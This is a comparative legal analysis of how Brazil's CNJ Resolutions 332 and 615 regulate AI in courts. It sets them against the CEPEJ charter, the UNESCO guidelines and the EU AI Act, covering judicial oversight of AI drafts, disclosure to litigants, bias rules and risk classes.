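# Brazil's rules on AI in courts compared with the CEPEJ charter, UNESCO guidance and the EU AI Act

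## The four frameworks and whom they bind

Courts in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming cases, search for precedents and transcribe hearings. Since chatbots became common, some judges have also used it to draft text. Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, or CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, issued its first rules on AI in courts in 2020 and replaced them in 2025 with a longer, more detailed set.

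The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts in 2018 and guidelines on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, in 2025. CEPEJ is part of the Council of Europe, which drew up the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the European Union (EU). UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines on AI in courts in 2025. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a general law on AI, with special duties for systems that help judges decide cases.

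Only the Brazilian rules and the AI Act are law. The CEPEJ charter and the UNESCO guidance are advisory, although some of their advice restates duties that courts already have under other laws.

### Brazil's council and its two resolutions

Brazil created the CNJ by constitutional amendment in 2004. The CNJ manages the judiciary and can issue regulations on how courts work, but it cannot decide cases or overturn judgments. On this view of its role, a program that a court buys or builds is an administrative matter, much like a filing system, even if a judge later relies on it to decide a case.

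The CNJ set out its authority in the preamble to its first rules, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020), or Resolution 332. It relied on Article 103-B of the Constitution, which requires it to ensure that the judiciary follows the principles of public administration. The same passage excepts the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court and the only one the CNJ cannot regulate. The exception covers that court's well-known AI tool, VICTOR, which is the first example of AI in courts that UNESCO (2024) gives in the consultation draft of its guidelines. VICTOR processes thousands of appeals to the court and helps to find those with "general repercussion", meaning importance beyond the parties.

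The CNJ's plenary approved Resolution 332 on 14 August 2020, and the resolution took effect on publication. The CNJ said it acted because Brazil had no specific rules on the ethics and governance of AI, and because Brazilian courts had already started numerous AI projects. It also cited CEPEJ's charter and borrowed some of the charter's principles.

Within three years the technology had changed. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça explained in the preamble to its second set of rules, *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), or Resolution 615, that it had written Resolution 332 for the tools of the time, which mostly helped courts manage cases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raised other problems, such as that they can invent sources. UNESCO listed Brazil, the United States and South Africa as countries where judges or lawyers had cited non-existent rulings after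 using a chatbot.

Before work on the replacement began, the CNJ's standing committee on information technology had given an opinion in a 2023 case, stressing the need to govern generative AI in particular. The CNJ then set up a working group to study the matter and propose rules. The English translation of the new rules, the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), dates the order creating the group to 30 November 2023. The CNJ held a public hearing from 25 to 27 September 2024 and took suggestions from judges, other legal professions, civil society, experts and companies. The plenary voted on the resolution on 18 February 2025, and the text is dated 11 March 2025.

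The working group's brief was generative AI, but the CNJ rewrote all of its AI rules. Resolution 332 had 31 articles, while Resolution 615 has 47, covers all kinds of AI, and adds an annex that classifies permitted uses as high or low risk.

Resolution 615 took effect 120 days after publication, when Resolution 332 lapsed. The new rules also covered systems that courts were already building or using, and courts had twelve months from publication to adapt them. About eight of those months were left when the resolution took effect. Both periods have now ended, the first no earlier than July 2025 and the second no earlier than March 2026, given the date on the resolution.

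Resolution 615 gives the main duties, such as assessing a tool's risk before use, to the court that develops the tool or contracts for it. It also defines a "developer" of AI, public or private, and makes both developers and courts responsible for internal guidelines. The CNJ's constitutional mandate covers the judiciary, so in practice it binds software companies through their contracts with courts. Suppliers must, for example, guarantee by contract that they will respect Brazil's data protection law. Courts may develop local tools suited to their own needs, provided they meet the resolution's standards for audit, monitoring and transparency.

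The Portuguese text of the resolution is the official one, and the English translation by the National Council of Justice (CNJ) differs from it on points of legal weight. In the Portuguese, the committee that helps the CNJ apply the resolution "will set" ("fixará") the criteria for risk assessment, but in the translation it "may" do so. The translation also omits the part of a ban that covers using personal profiles to justify decisions in labour cases.

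### CEPEJ's charter and the texts built on it

CEPEJ adopted its European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems (the Charter) in December 2018, some twenty months before Resolution 332. The Charter addresses the ministries and courts that introduce AI tools and the private companies that design them, a wider group than the CNJ could address. It does not bind any of them. It is a statement of principles that states do not ratify, and CEPEJ has no sanctions to enforce it.

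The CEPEJ Charter's influence has come through other bodies' rules. Brazil is not a member of the Council of Europe, but the CNJ cited the Charter as one of its grounds for Resolution 332, and the principles it copied from the Charter became binding on Brazilian courts. The preamble to Resolution 615, issued five years later, refers to Resolution 332, the working group and the hearing, but not to the Charter or any other foreign model.

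In December 2023, CEPEJ published an assessment tool for courts to check particular products against the Charter's general principles, and it revised the tool in June 2025. The tool breaks the principles down into numbered risks, such as a system giving one party to a trial an unfair advantage or generative AI producing legal provisions that do not exist.

The most recent step is CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025; "the CEPEJ guidelines"), which CEPEJ adopted at its plenary meeting in Strasbourg on 4 and 5 December 2025. Its working group on cyberjustice and AI prepared them with a Spanish judge, Javier Ercilla García, as expert. They are addressed to the authorities that run the justice system and to judicial professionals, a narrower audience than the Charter's. A survey two months earlier suggests why CEPEJ thought the guidelines necessary.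 Of the 43 member states contacted, 33 replied, and 46% of those said their courts used generative AI, mostly to summarise documents and for other editorial help. Many of these courts used standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT.

CEPEJ offers the guidelines as practical advice, though some passages are worded like law, such as the statement that AI outputs "shall never be binding on judges". CEPEJ ties many of its points to the European Convention on Human Rights, especially the right to a fair trial in Article 6, and the Convention binds the Council of Europe's member states. A court that let a program decide a case would therefore risk breaching the Convention as well as the guidelines. Recommendations without that legal basis, such as preferring customised tools to off-the-shelf ones, are only advice. CEPEJ refers to the AI Act "where applicable" because many of the states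 it serves are outside the EU, and it offers those states the Act's list of banned practices as an illustration.

### UNESCO's guidelines

Of the four frameworks, UNESCO's has the widest reach and the least legal force. In 2021 its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text on AI in general. UNESCO then produced teaching material for judges, the Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary. Pingen, in the criminal law journal eucrim, describes a new course by UNESCO and the University of Oxford that draws on the toolkit. Neither text told courts how to handle staff use of tools such as ChatGPT.

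Between September 2023 and April 2024, UNESCO surveyed judicial operators about AI. More than 500 people in 96 countries took part, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024). UNESCO found that 93% were familiar with AI and 44% already used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% reported that their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) adds that 73% wanted mandatory regulation.

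UNESCO's "judicial operators" include prosecutors and practising lawyers as well as judges and court staff, so the 44% is not the share of judges who use AI, although people often quote these figures as if they described judges. The sample also averages five or six people per country, which is too few to show much about any one judiciary. The gap between 44% and 9% is still wide enough to support UNESCO's modest conclusion that AI use was more common than guidance on it.

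Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, wrote the first draft of UNESCO's guidelines, and experts from several continents commented on it. UNESCO opened the third draft to public consultation until 5 September 2024. That draft had thirteen principles, followed by separate advice for organisations (courts and the bodies that govern them) and individuals (judges and their support staff). UNESCO listed Brazil's 2020 rules among the few official texts then in existence, and they were the oldest on the list.

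UNESCO meant to publish the final version in November 2024 but took a year longer. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) says the launch took place on 4 December 2025 at a conference in London. That was also the first day of the meeting at which CEPEJ adopted its own guidelines. UNESCO's final version has fifteen principles, more than the draft, and addresses both judicial institutions and individual judges. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes the guidelines as a reference point for national and local rules, which countries can adapt to their own legal systems.

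That has already happened at least once, in Paraguay, where the Supreme Court adopted a regulation, with UNESCO's support, that requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* notes that the regulation is in line with the guidelines. As with the Charter and Resolution 332, a national authority with power over courts turned an international body's advice into an obligation.

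### The AI Act and its postponed duties

Unlike the CNJ, which regulates courts as such, the EU AI Act regulates people and organisations according to what they do with an AI system. The two main roles are provider and deployer. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer*, which can be a public body, uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. A court that buys a drafting program is therefore a deployer, and the company that made it is the provider. A court that builds a program and puts it into service under its own name is both.

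The EU AI Act defines "provider" much as Resolution 615 defines "developer", but the Act places duties directly on the company, wherever it is based. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers in third countries who place systems on the EU market. A Brazilian company that sold a research tool to courts in Lisbon would be subject to EU law as a provider. If it sold the same tool to courts in São Paulo, the CNJ's rules would apply to it mainly through its contract.

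The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, as has a duty to promote AI literacy, meaning the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. This duty covers courts as deployers. The EU has since softened it with amended wording, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which requires measures to support literacy but specifies that nobody has to guarantee a particular level.

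The duties that matter most for courts apply to high-risk systems, a class of permitted systems that includes those meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission presented a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part of it became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems used in justice to 2 December 2027. The legislators explained that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them.

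If a provider put a high-risk system on the market or into service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The provision does not mention courts, but they are public authorities in the ordinary sense of the term. According to the recitals to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the date that counts is that of the first unit of a given type and model, so later units can benefit too. A company that installed a new drafting program in one court in November 2027 could supply the same program, with its design unchanged, to other courts during 2028 and 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties until the 2030 deadline, which would apply to every court's copy. By contrast, the CNJ gave Brazilian courts twelve months to bring their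 existing systems into line.

As of December 2026, Resolution 615 is the only one of these texts that already imposes binding duties on courts specific to high-risk AI.

| Text | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 332 | CNJ | August 2020 | Brazilian courts, except the Supreme Federal Court | Binding | No longer in force |
| Resolution 615 | CNJ | March 2025 | Brazilian courts, except the Supreme Federal Court | Binding | In force; time to adapt is over |
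| The Charter | CEPEJ | December 2018 | Public and private actors | Advisory | Current, with an assessment tool revised in June 2025 |
| CEPEJ guidelines | CEPEJ | December 2025 | Justice authorities and judicial professionals | Advisory | Current |
| UNESCO guidelines | UNESCO | December 2025 | Judicial institutions and judges | Advisory | Current |
| AI Act | EU | 2024, amended July 2026 | Providers and deployers, including courts | Binding | Bans and literacy duty apply; high-risk duties for justice systems from 2 December 2027, and by 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities |

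## Human control, equal treatment and disclosure

The CNJ's Resolution 332 adopted most of the Charter's ideas about human control of AI and added detail. Resolution 615 kept those rules and spelled out the judge's duty to check what a program produces. It also let judges decide whether to tell the parties about their use of generative AI, whereas the CEPEJ guidelines give parties a right to know.

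### The Charter's principles in Resolution 332

CEPEJ set out five principles in the Charter. Each has a counterpart in the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 332* (2020).

| Charter principle | Content | Chapters of Resolution 332 |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for fundamental rights | Tools must be compatible with fundamental rights, such as a fair trial | II |
| Non-discrimination | Tools must not create or worsen discrimination between individuals or groups | III, and the rule on diverse teams in VIII |
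| Quality and security | Certified sources, unaltered data, multidisciplinary design, a secure technical environment | V and VI, and the rule on mixed teams in VIII |
| Transparency, impartiality and fairness | Understandable data processing, open to external audit | IV and IX |
| "Under user control" | Users are informed and control their own choices | VII |

Chapter VII of Resolution 332 borrows most clearly from the CEPEJ Charter. In a note on the Charter, CEPEJ (2018) said a judge should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result at any time, and to depart from that result because of the specifics of the case. Article 17 likewise requires systems to let people inside the court review a proposed decision and its data, without obliging them to follow the proposal.

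Souza (2022), in *Ética e inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário*, compared the main provisions of Resolution 332 with the Charter. He found the Charter's influence undeniable but the Brazilian text deeper and more detailed. His main criticism concerned transparency. Article 8 defines the term at length, including documented risks and a human-auditable explanation of any proposed decision, but no provision clearly requires courts to meet that definition. Article 25 requires full transparency "in accountability", which Souza thought might leave out the design and development stages. The CNJ has since addressed much of this in Article 12 of Resolution 615, which requires courts to publish reports on what their systems do, what data they process and how people supervise them.

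Souza also thought Brazil stricter than Europe on automated decisions, concluding that it had ruled out any that bind the parties. Under the Charter, users must be told whether a tool's solution is binding, which implies that some solutions may be. Resolution 332 treats every output as a proposal for a human authority to examine. Souza's contrast relies on a few words in the Charter, which also protects access to a judge. The difference has since narrowed, as CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines recommend prohibiting the total automation of judicial decisions.

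According to Souza, the CEPEJ Charter entitles litigants to know before or during a case that AI is processing it, and to object so that a court hears the case directly. The CNJ adopted the duty to inform but not the right to object, and Resolution 615 does not add that right.

In the same year, Morais and Silva, in *Projeto Victor e MCDA-C*, checked two Brazilian tools against both texts, using published descriptions rather than running the programs. VICTOR, the Supreme Federal Court's classifier, identifies and sorts the documents in an appeal with an average accuracy of 85%. It takes about five seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a member of staff. MCDA-C drafts judgments by finding similar past cases and reusing the decisions. Its developers built it on 3,542 child custody judgments from a court in Joinville, in southern Brazil. They tested it from January to May 2019, and by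 the end the judge could not tell its judgments from his own.

Morais and Silva concluded that both tools satisfied the first four principles. They could not judge MCDA-C on user control because no court was using it. VICTOR fell short on this principle because parties could not challenge its classification.

The criticism of VICTOR is more convincing than the findings of compliance. Morais and Silva reasoned that MCDA-C does not discriminate, since it draws on judgments written by judges, who have a duty of impartiality. They conceded that a prejudiced judge would have passed that prejudice on to the program, but they did not compare outcomes for, say, mothers and fathers. Resolution 332 can serve only as a benchmark for VICTOR, which is outside the CNJ's authority.

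### Human control as a freedom and as a duty

All the frameworks leave the decision to the judge, but they differ on whether human control means that the judge can review the program's output or must review it.

The Charter and Resolution 332 treat human control mostly as a freedom. Article 19 of the resolution adds that systems that help write decisions must allow the competent judge to supervise them. A duty to review appears only indirectly, in Article 18, which requires the notice to litigants to explain that the competent authority always examines the AI's proposal.

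Resolution 615 keeps the freedom and adds duties. In the translation by the National Council of Justice, Article 32 requires models that let users examine the generated content in detail, see the assumptions and methods behind it, and correct it. No system may restrict or replace the users' "final authority". These "internal users" include court staff as well as judges. Article 34 separately requires systems to include human supervision and let the competent judge change any output.

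Article 2(V) makes human participation and supervision a principle at all stages of development and implementation, except where courts use AI as an auxiliary tool to increase efficiency, automate purely accessory or procedural services, and support decisions. Read alone, this exception covers almost anything a court would buy, including a program that drafts judgments. But Articles 32 and 34 contain no such exception, and Article 3(VII) requires supervision suited to the risk throughout a system's life. The more sensible reading is that the judge must keep control of the result, but courts need not have a person at every step of an auxiliary tool's work. For example, a transcription program can run unattended as long as someone can correct the transcript afterwards. The wording is still loose enough for a court to argue for a broader exception.

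Because only judges hold judicial power, CEPEJ's guidelines advise courts not to delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI, and to guarantee meaningful access to a human judge. Judges should review all AI output thoroughly before using it. They need not justify rejecting a suggestion, and they should be able to opt out of receiving suggestions. CEPEJ also advises developers not to prioritize persuasiveness, since a persuasive draft can unduly influence a judge.

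CEPEJ recommends that procedural law determine when the system is used, so that judges do not have to activate it. This is hard to reconcile with its insistence that use must never be mandatory. Presumably the system would run by default and a judge could switch it off or ignore it.

The AI Act treats control largely as a matter of design. Under Article 14, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The court, as deployer, must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Recital 61 adds that the final decision must remain a human-driven activity, although a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty itself. CEPEJ's *Assessment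 Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025) contains nearly the same sentence.

Human oversight is also one of UNESCO's principles. The consultation draft of UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) aimed to align AI in courts with justice, human rights and the rule of law. The guidelines are advisory, so they cannot require judges to check AI output.

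### A judge who signs every draft unread

The Charter and Resolution 332 both leave judges free to reject drafts written by a program. Both texts assume that somebody looks at the output, but neither directly forbids a judge from signing every draft unread.

Resolution 615 prohibits the use of generative AI as an autonomous decision-maker without "guidance, interpretation, verification, and review by the judge", who remains fully responsible. This rule appears in Article 19(3)(II) for tools that judges obtain for themselves and in Article 20(IV) for tools that courts procure. Article 33(1) has the same effect for programs that courts build themselves, because it requires a competent authority always to review the program's proposal and issue the final decision. Itabira Online reported that Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the CNJ councillor who supervised the drafting, promised that nobody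 would be judged by a robot.

In a Council of Europe state, the judge would also be ignoring CEPEJ's advice and risking a breach of the Convention. Under the AI Act, a provider that made oversight possible and a court that assigned it to a trained judge would have done much of what is required of them, even if the judge never opened a draft. No article requires the judge to read the drafts, so the main prohibition would have to come from national law on judicial duties.

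Unsupervised use of AI is harder to detect than to prohibit. Under Article 19(6) of Resolution 615, the court's internal system must automatically record any use of generative AI in drafting a judicial act. The entry shows that the judge or a clerk used the program, but not whether anyone read the result. Article 13(II) goes further by requiring high-risk systems to record the degree of human supervision that contributed to their results, but the resolution does not define "degree". A court could record how long a draft stayed open and how much of it the judge changed, but it is not required to use those measures.

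Even good measures of human control would be ambiguous in a single case, because a judge who reads a sound draft and agrees with it signs the same text as one who never opened it. A pattern across cases would be stronger evidence. If a judge signed forty long judgments within ten minutes, for example, it would be difficult to explain how the judge had read them all.

CEPEJ's advice on traceability is better suited to finding such patterns because it refers to detailed logs of inputs, errors and users' interactions with the system. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Those logs are mainly for tracing risks and faults in the system, though an inspector might also learn something about the judge from them.

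### Bias that a court cannot remove

A judge who reads every draft carefully can still miss discrimination, because it may show only across many cases. Morais and Silva cite COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A study of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, found that the program wrongly marked black defendants as future offenders almost twice as often as white defendants.

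Article 8 of Resolution 615 requires continuous validation of each AI system, with auditing or monitoring of the decisions it suggests and periodic reports on the system's effect on fair judgment. If discriminatory bias appears, the court must correct it and may suspend the system in the meantime. If the court cannot remove the bias, it must discontinue the system, cancel the project's registration and write a report explaining why.

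Article 7 of Resolution 332, which predates Resolution 615, already required courts to check models for prejudice before use and to abandon any whose bias they could not eliminate. In 2025 the CNJ added monitoring throughout a system's life and the possibility of independent review of the final report. It may also have narrowed the concept of bias, since Resolution 332 covered discriminatory bias "of any nature", while the definition in Resolution 615 concerns "illegal or abusive" bias that produces wrongful discrimination.

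None of the other frameworks has quite the same rule. CEPEJ's assessment tool advises courts to reconsider deploying a system if they cannot identify the cause of its bias, or if they take no measures against the discrimination it may cause. A court that has identified the cause of a bias and reduced it, but cannot eliminate it, could therefore still use the system under CEPEJ's advice but not under Brazil's rule. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate it. Providers must correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaches the Act, but the Act does not treat bias that cannot be removed as a separate reason to stop using a system.

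Brazil's rule is the firmest of these, but it depends on a judgment of what counts as bias, which the CNJ has not defined. There are several ways to measure bias, and they can conflict. CEPEJ's guidelines mention two. *Demographic parity* means that a program gives a certain result at similar rates across groups, and *equalised odds* means that its rates of correct and false positives are similar across groups. Suppose 50 of 100 claims from one region are urgent, against 20 of 100 from another. A program that identifies urgent claims without error would flag 50 and 20, which satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity. Resolution 615 does not specify which result would count as bias, so two courts could test the same program and reach opposite conclusions about whether to shut it down.

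### Telling the parties

Brazil and CEPEJ differ most sharply on what the parties learn about their own case. Under Article 19(6) of Resolution 615, a ruling "may" mention that generative AI helped to draft it, at the judge's discretion, and Article 33(3) confirms that the choice belongs to whoever signs. The court's system must log the use for statistics, monitoring and audit. Litigants are entitled to clear information about AI in the services they receive, which courts provide through system notices, guides and other educational material. A litigant may therefore learn that the court uses a drafting program without learning whether it was used for the judgment in her case.

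Resolution 332 allowed no such discretion. Article 18 required courts to inform outside users, including parties and lawyers, about intelligent systems in the services provided to them. "Services" is vague, and a court could have argued that a general notice was enough. But Souza read the article as covering AI that supports a judicial decision. If that reading is right, the CNJ loosened its rule in 2025.

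CEPEJ recommends that courts document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and states that parties have the right to know which parts of a ruling were prepared with its help. It also suggests that courts may require parties and their lawyers to disclose their own use of generative AI, with sanctions for not doing so. Paraguay's UNESCO-backed regulation also requires disclosure.

The AI Act will impose a narrower duty. Under Article 26(11), deployers of listed high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about natural persons must tell those people that they are subject to the system. For courts, this is among the postponed high-risk duties. It does not cover tools outside the high-risk class, or require notice to companies that are parties to a case, because they are not natural persons.

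There is a reasonable case for letting judges decide whether to label a ruling as AI-assisted. Judges are responsible for the whole ruling whatever help they had, and they do not usually disclose that a clerk wrote the first draft. A mandatory label could lead losing parties to attack the software instead of the reasoning. If the duty covered spelling corrections and summaries, nearly every ruling would soon carry a label, and readers would learn little from it. The court can still examine the log to see how judges use the tools.

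The comparison with clerks is limited, however, because a clerk can explain where a citation came from and rarely invents one. Since judges have discretion over disclosure, a ruling that doesn't mention AI may have been written with no AI help or a great deal of it. The judges who checked the AI's output least have the most reason not to mention it. The log does not solve this problem for litigants, since Resolution 615 gives parties no express right to see the entry for their own case.

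On balance, the case against discretion over disclosure is stronger, at least where AI contributed to the reasoning or the account of the facts. Brazilian courts must record the use anyway, so telling the parties would take little extra work. CEPEJ's version may be too demanding in practice, because after several rounds of editing a judge may be unable to tell which elements came from the program.

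### What a litigant needs in order to contest a decision

To file an ordinary appeal, a litigant may not need to know whether the court used AI. Citing a non-existent precedent or misreading a contract is a ground of appeal whether a person or AI wrote the passage, and the litigant can see the error in the ruling.

A litigant who complains that the judge did not really decide would need to know that a program contributed, to which parts, from what material, and what the judge did with the draft. In Brazil, the judge chooses whether to disclose even that a program contributed. CEPEJ's right to know covers the program's involvement and which parts it contributed to, and its guidelines also recommend that systems indicate the source of each statement they generate. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person adversely affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output has a right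 to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these texts gives the parties an express right to compare the program's draft with the signed ruling, although that comparison would often be the best evidence.

A litigant alleging discrimination would need even more information, because they would have to show how the system treated other people. Only audits or statistics could provide that.

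Resolution 615 defines explainability as a clear understanding, "whenever technically possible", of how the AI reaches its "decisions". CEPEJ sets a much higher standard and recommends only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Large language models do not strictly meet that standard, so the recommendation, taken literally, would exclude most of the tools that the guidelines are about.

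Being able to question an AI result matters as much as being informed about it. Resolution 615 lists contestability among its principles, defined as the possibility of questioning and reviewing AI results, but sets out no procedure for parties. CEPEJ recommends specific procedures for challenging "AI-influenced" decisions and leaves their design to states. Morais and Silva noted, for example, that lawyers and parties knew the VICTOR program was classifying their appeals but had no way to request a different classification.

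## Which uses are banned, high-risk or low-risk

Resolution 615 and the AI Act both ban some uses of AI and place their heaviest duties on high-risk uses. They largely agree on transcription, anonymisation and the weighing of evidence. They disagree about programs that draft judgments or find precedents based on the facts of a case, which Brazil generally treats as low-risk and the European Commission considers high-risk.

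### How each text sorts uses

Appendix II of the CEPEJ Charter grades uses by how cautious courts should be, but the grades create no duties. CEPEJ encourages better searching of case law, chatbots that help people find legal information, and statistics for managing courts. It accepts online dispute resolution and scales of compensation for civil disputes if courts take considerable methodological precautions. It calls for more scientific study before anyone profiles judges or forecasts rulings. It has the "most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases and tying judges to the mass of earlier decisions.

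Resolution 332 had no such scale, but Article 23 discouraged the use of AI in criminal cases, especially models that suggest predictive decisions. It made an exception for programs that help to calculate sentences, check whether a defendant is a repeat offender or sort files. A program checking for repeat offending was not allowed to suggest a conclusion worse for the defendant than the judge would have reached alone. That safeguard was hard to apply because nobody can observe what the judge would have decided without the program.

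In Resolution 615, the CNJ replaced this caution with a ban on four kinds of system (Article 10) and an annex that lists five high-risk purposes, AR1 to AR5 (*alto risco*), and eight low-risk purposes, BR1 to BR8 (*baixo risco*). The court classifies its own tool, considering factors such as the potential impact on fundamental rights and the "intended and potential uses".

Under the AI Act, the provider initially classifies the system based on the purpose it intends for it. Point 8(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar use in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures with legal effects for the parties. Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments. Article 6(3) exempts some listed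 systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks.

UNESCO organises its guidelines by principle and audience rather than by risk class.

The two binding texts also treat unlisted uses differently. Annex III of the EU AI Act is exhaustive, so a court tool that matches none of its entries is not high-risk under it. Resolution 615 has no default class for unlisted uses. For example, a chatbot that tells visitors to a court's website which documents they need fits only loosely under BR1, which covers routine procedural and administrative tasks.

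The most detailed official reading of point 8(a) is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but there was no sign of it by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national supervisors are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

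The table compares the Brazilian annex with the Commission's draft.

| Use | Resolution 615 | AI Act, as the Commission's draft reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting incoming cases by type | Low-risk (BR1), with a human supervisor | Exempt under Article 6(3), unless the system also gives a substantive view on admissibility |
| Transcribing hearings | Low-risk (BR7), with a final human review | Not high-risk, though this could change if AI then selects the key arguments |
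| Anonymising documents | Low-risk (BR8) | Not high-risk |
| Finding precedents from the facts of a case | Low-risk (BR2), as support for a human assessment | High-risk, unlike a keyword search |
| Drafting a judgment | Low-risk (BR4), if the judge gives instructions, supervises and finalises the text | High-risk |
| Weighing evidence | High-risk (AR2), in contentious cases | High-risk, unlike searching evidence or putting documented events in order |
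| Reaching a conclusion on how the law applies to the facts | High-risk (AR4) | High-risk |

The European Commission treats a system as high-risk if it helps with either research or application, although the Act joins the two with "and". Court-appointed experts may count as acting on the court's behalf, in which case point 8(a) covers their AI tools. It does not cover tools for the parties' own lawyers.

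### Supervision as a condition of low risk

Most of the disagreement comes from how much weight each side gives to human supervision. In Brazil, supervision helps determine a use's risk class. BR4 covers supporting texts for judicial acts "provided that the judge supervises and finalizes the document", and BR1, BR6 and BR7 also require human supervision or review. BR2 and BR3 require that the tool not replace human evaluation.

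The European Commission takes the opposite view in paragraph 70 of its draft. Only the intended purpose matters, and human involvement cannot change it. The provider of a high-risk system must make oversight possible, so oversight cannot also be a reason for taking the system out of that class. A provider therefore cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring somebody to check the output. The Commission does accept that the type and degree of human involvement may help to show that the system's own task is merely procedural or preparatory.

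The Brazilian approach has some merit because a draft that a judge rewrites line by line is less dangerous than one the judge signs unread, and putting both in the same risk class will create some unnecessary work. But a court assigns the class before or at the start of deployment, when it can only promise supervision. The logs need not record whether a judge read a draft, so the court may never find out that the supervision required for low risk did not happen.

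Resolution 615 doesn't specify how to classify a drafting tool without a supervising judge. Such a tool no longer meets BR4, but it does not automatically match any of the high-risk entries. If the tool makes review impossible, Article 10 bans it. If review is possible but the judge neglects it, the judge is breaking the rule on verification, and the tool's class is unclear.

The boundary between BR4 and AR4 is also unclear. AR4 covers "formulating conclusive judgments" about how rules or precedents apply to concrete facts, including the amount of damages. Almost every judgment contains such a conclusion, so a program that drafts a whole judgment seems to fit both entries. In the English translation, BR4 ends with a phrase about the judge's instructions, "especially decisions on preliminary matters and substantive issues". This could mean that the low-risk class mainly covers such decisions,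 or that the judge's instructions must settle those issues before the program writes anything.

The second reading is better, because under the first AR4 would cover little. Suppose a judge decides that a claim is out of time and uses a program to write up that conclusion. This falls under BR4, because the judge has already applied the law. If the program instead analyses the file, determines that the claim is out of time and drafts the dismissal, this falls under AR4, even if the judge later agrees. MCDA-C, which reuses decisions from similar custody cases, is closer to this second situation.

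Under the Commission's draft, a program that drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders for undisputed debts is high-risk, even if it works from structured data and legal templates. Such a program is too close to the decision to qualify for an exemption.

### BR5 and the Article 6(3) filter

BR5 covers improving or formatting work that a person has already done, provided the substantive result stays the same, and preparing for a high-risk activity. These two uses correspond closely to two of the four conditions in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act.

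| Article 6(3) condition | Closest Brazilian entry |
|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | BR1 |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | BR5, first part |
| (c) Detecting decision-making patterns or deviations from them | BR2 |
| (d) A task preparatory to a listed assessment | BR5, second part |

The resemblance suggests borrowing, although the preamble to Resolution 615 mentions no foreign model. The limits differ, though. A provider under the AI Act needs to meet only one condition, but the European Commission wants each condition read narrowly because these are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The system must not materially influence the outcome of the decision.

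Under condition (a), a program may sort documents into fixed categories, but it may not score them or label some "less useful". Under (b), it may polish the wording of a judgment without changing the content. It may also compare a judge's finished draft with the case file and list factual points the draft seems to have missed, as long as it does not suggest how to resolve them. Under (d), it may supply general material, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not a recommendation on the case.

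The two regimes differ most clearly on condition (c). In the Commission's draft, the human assessment must be complete before the program compares it with earlier decisions, and any change must follow a proper human review. BR2 has no such rule about timing, so a Brazilian court could show a judge the usual outcome in similar cases before she has decided, and still call the tool low-risk. That would influence her more than a later check, because she may start from the usual outcome and look for reasons to depart from it.

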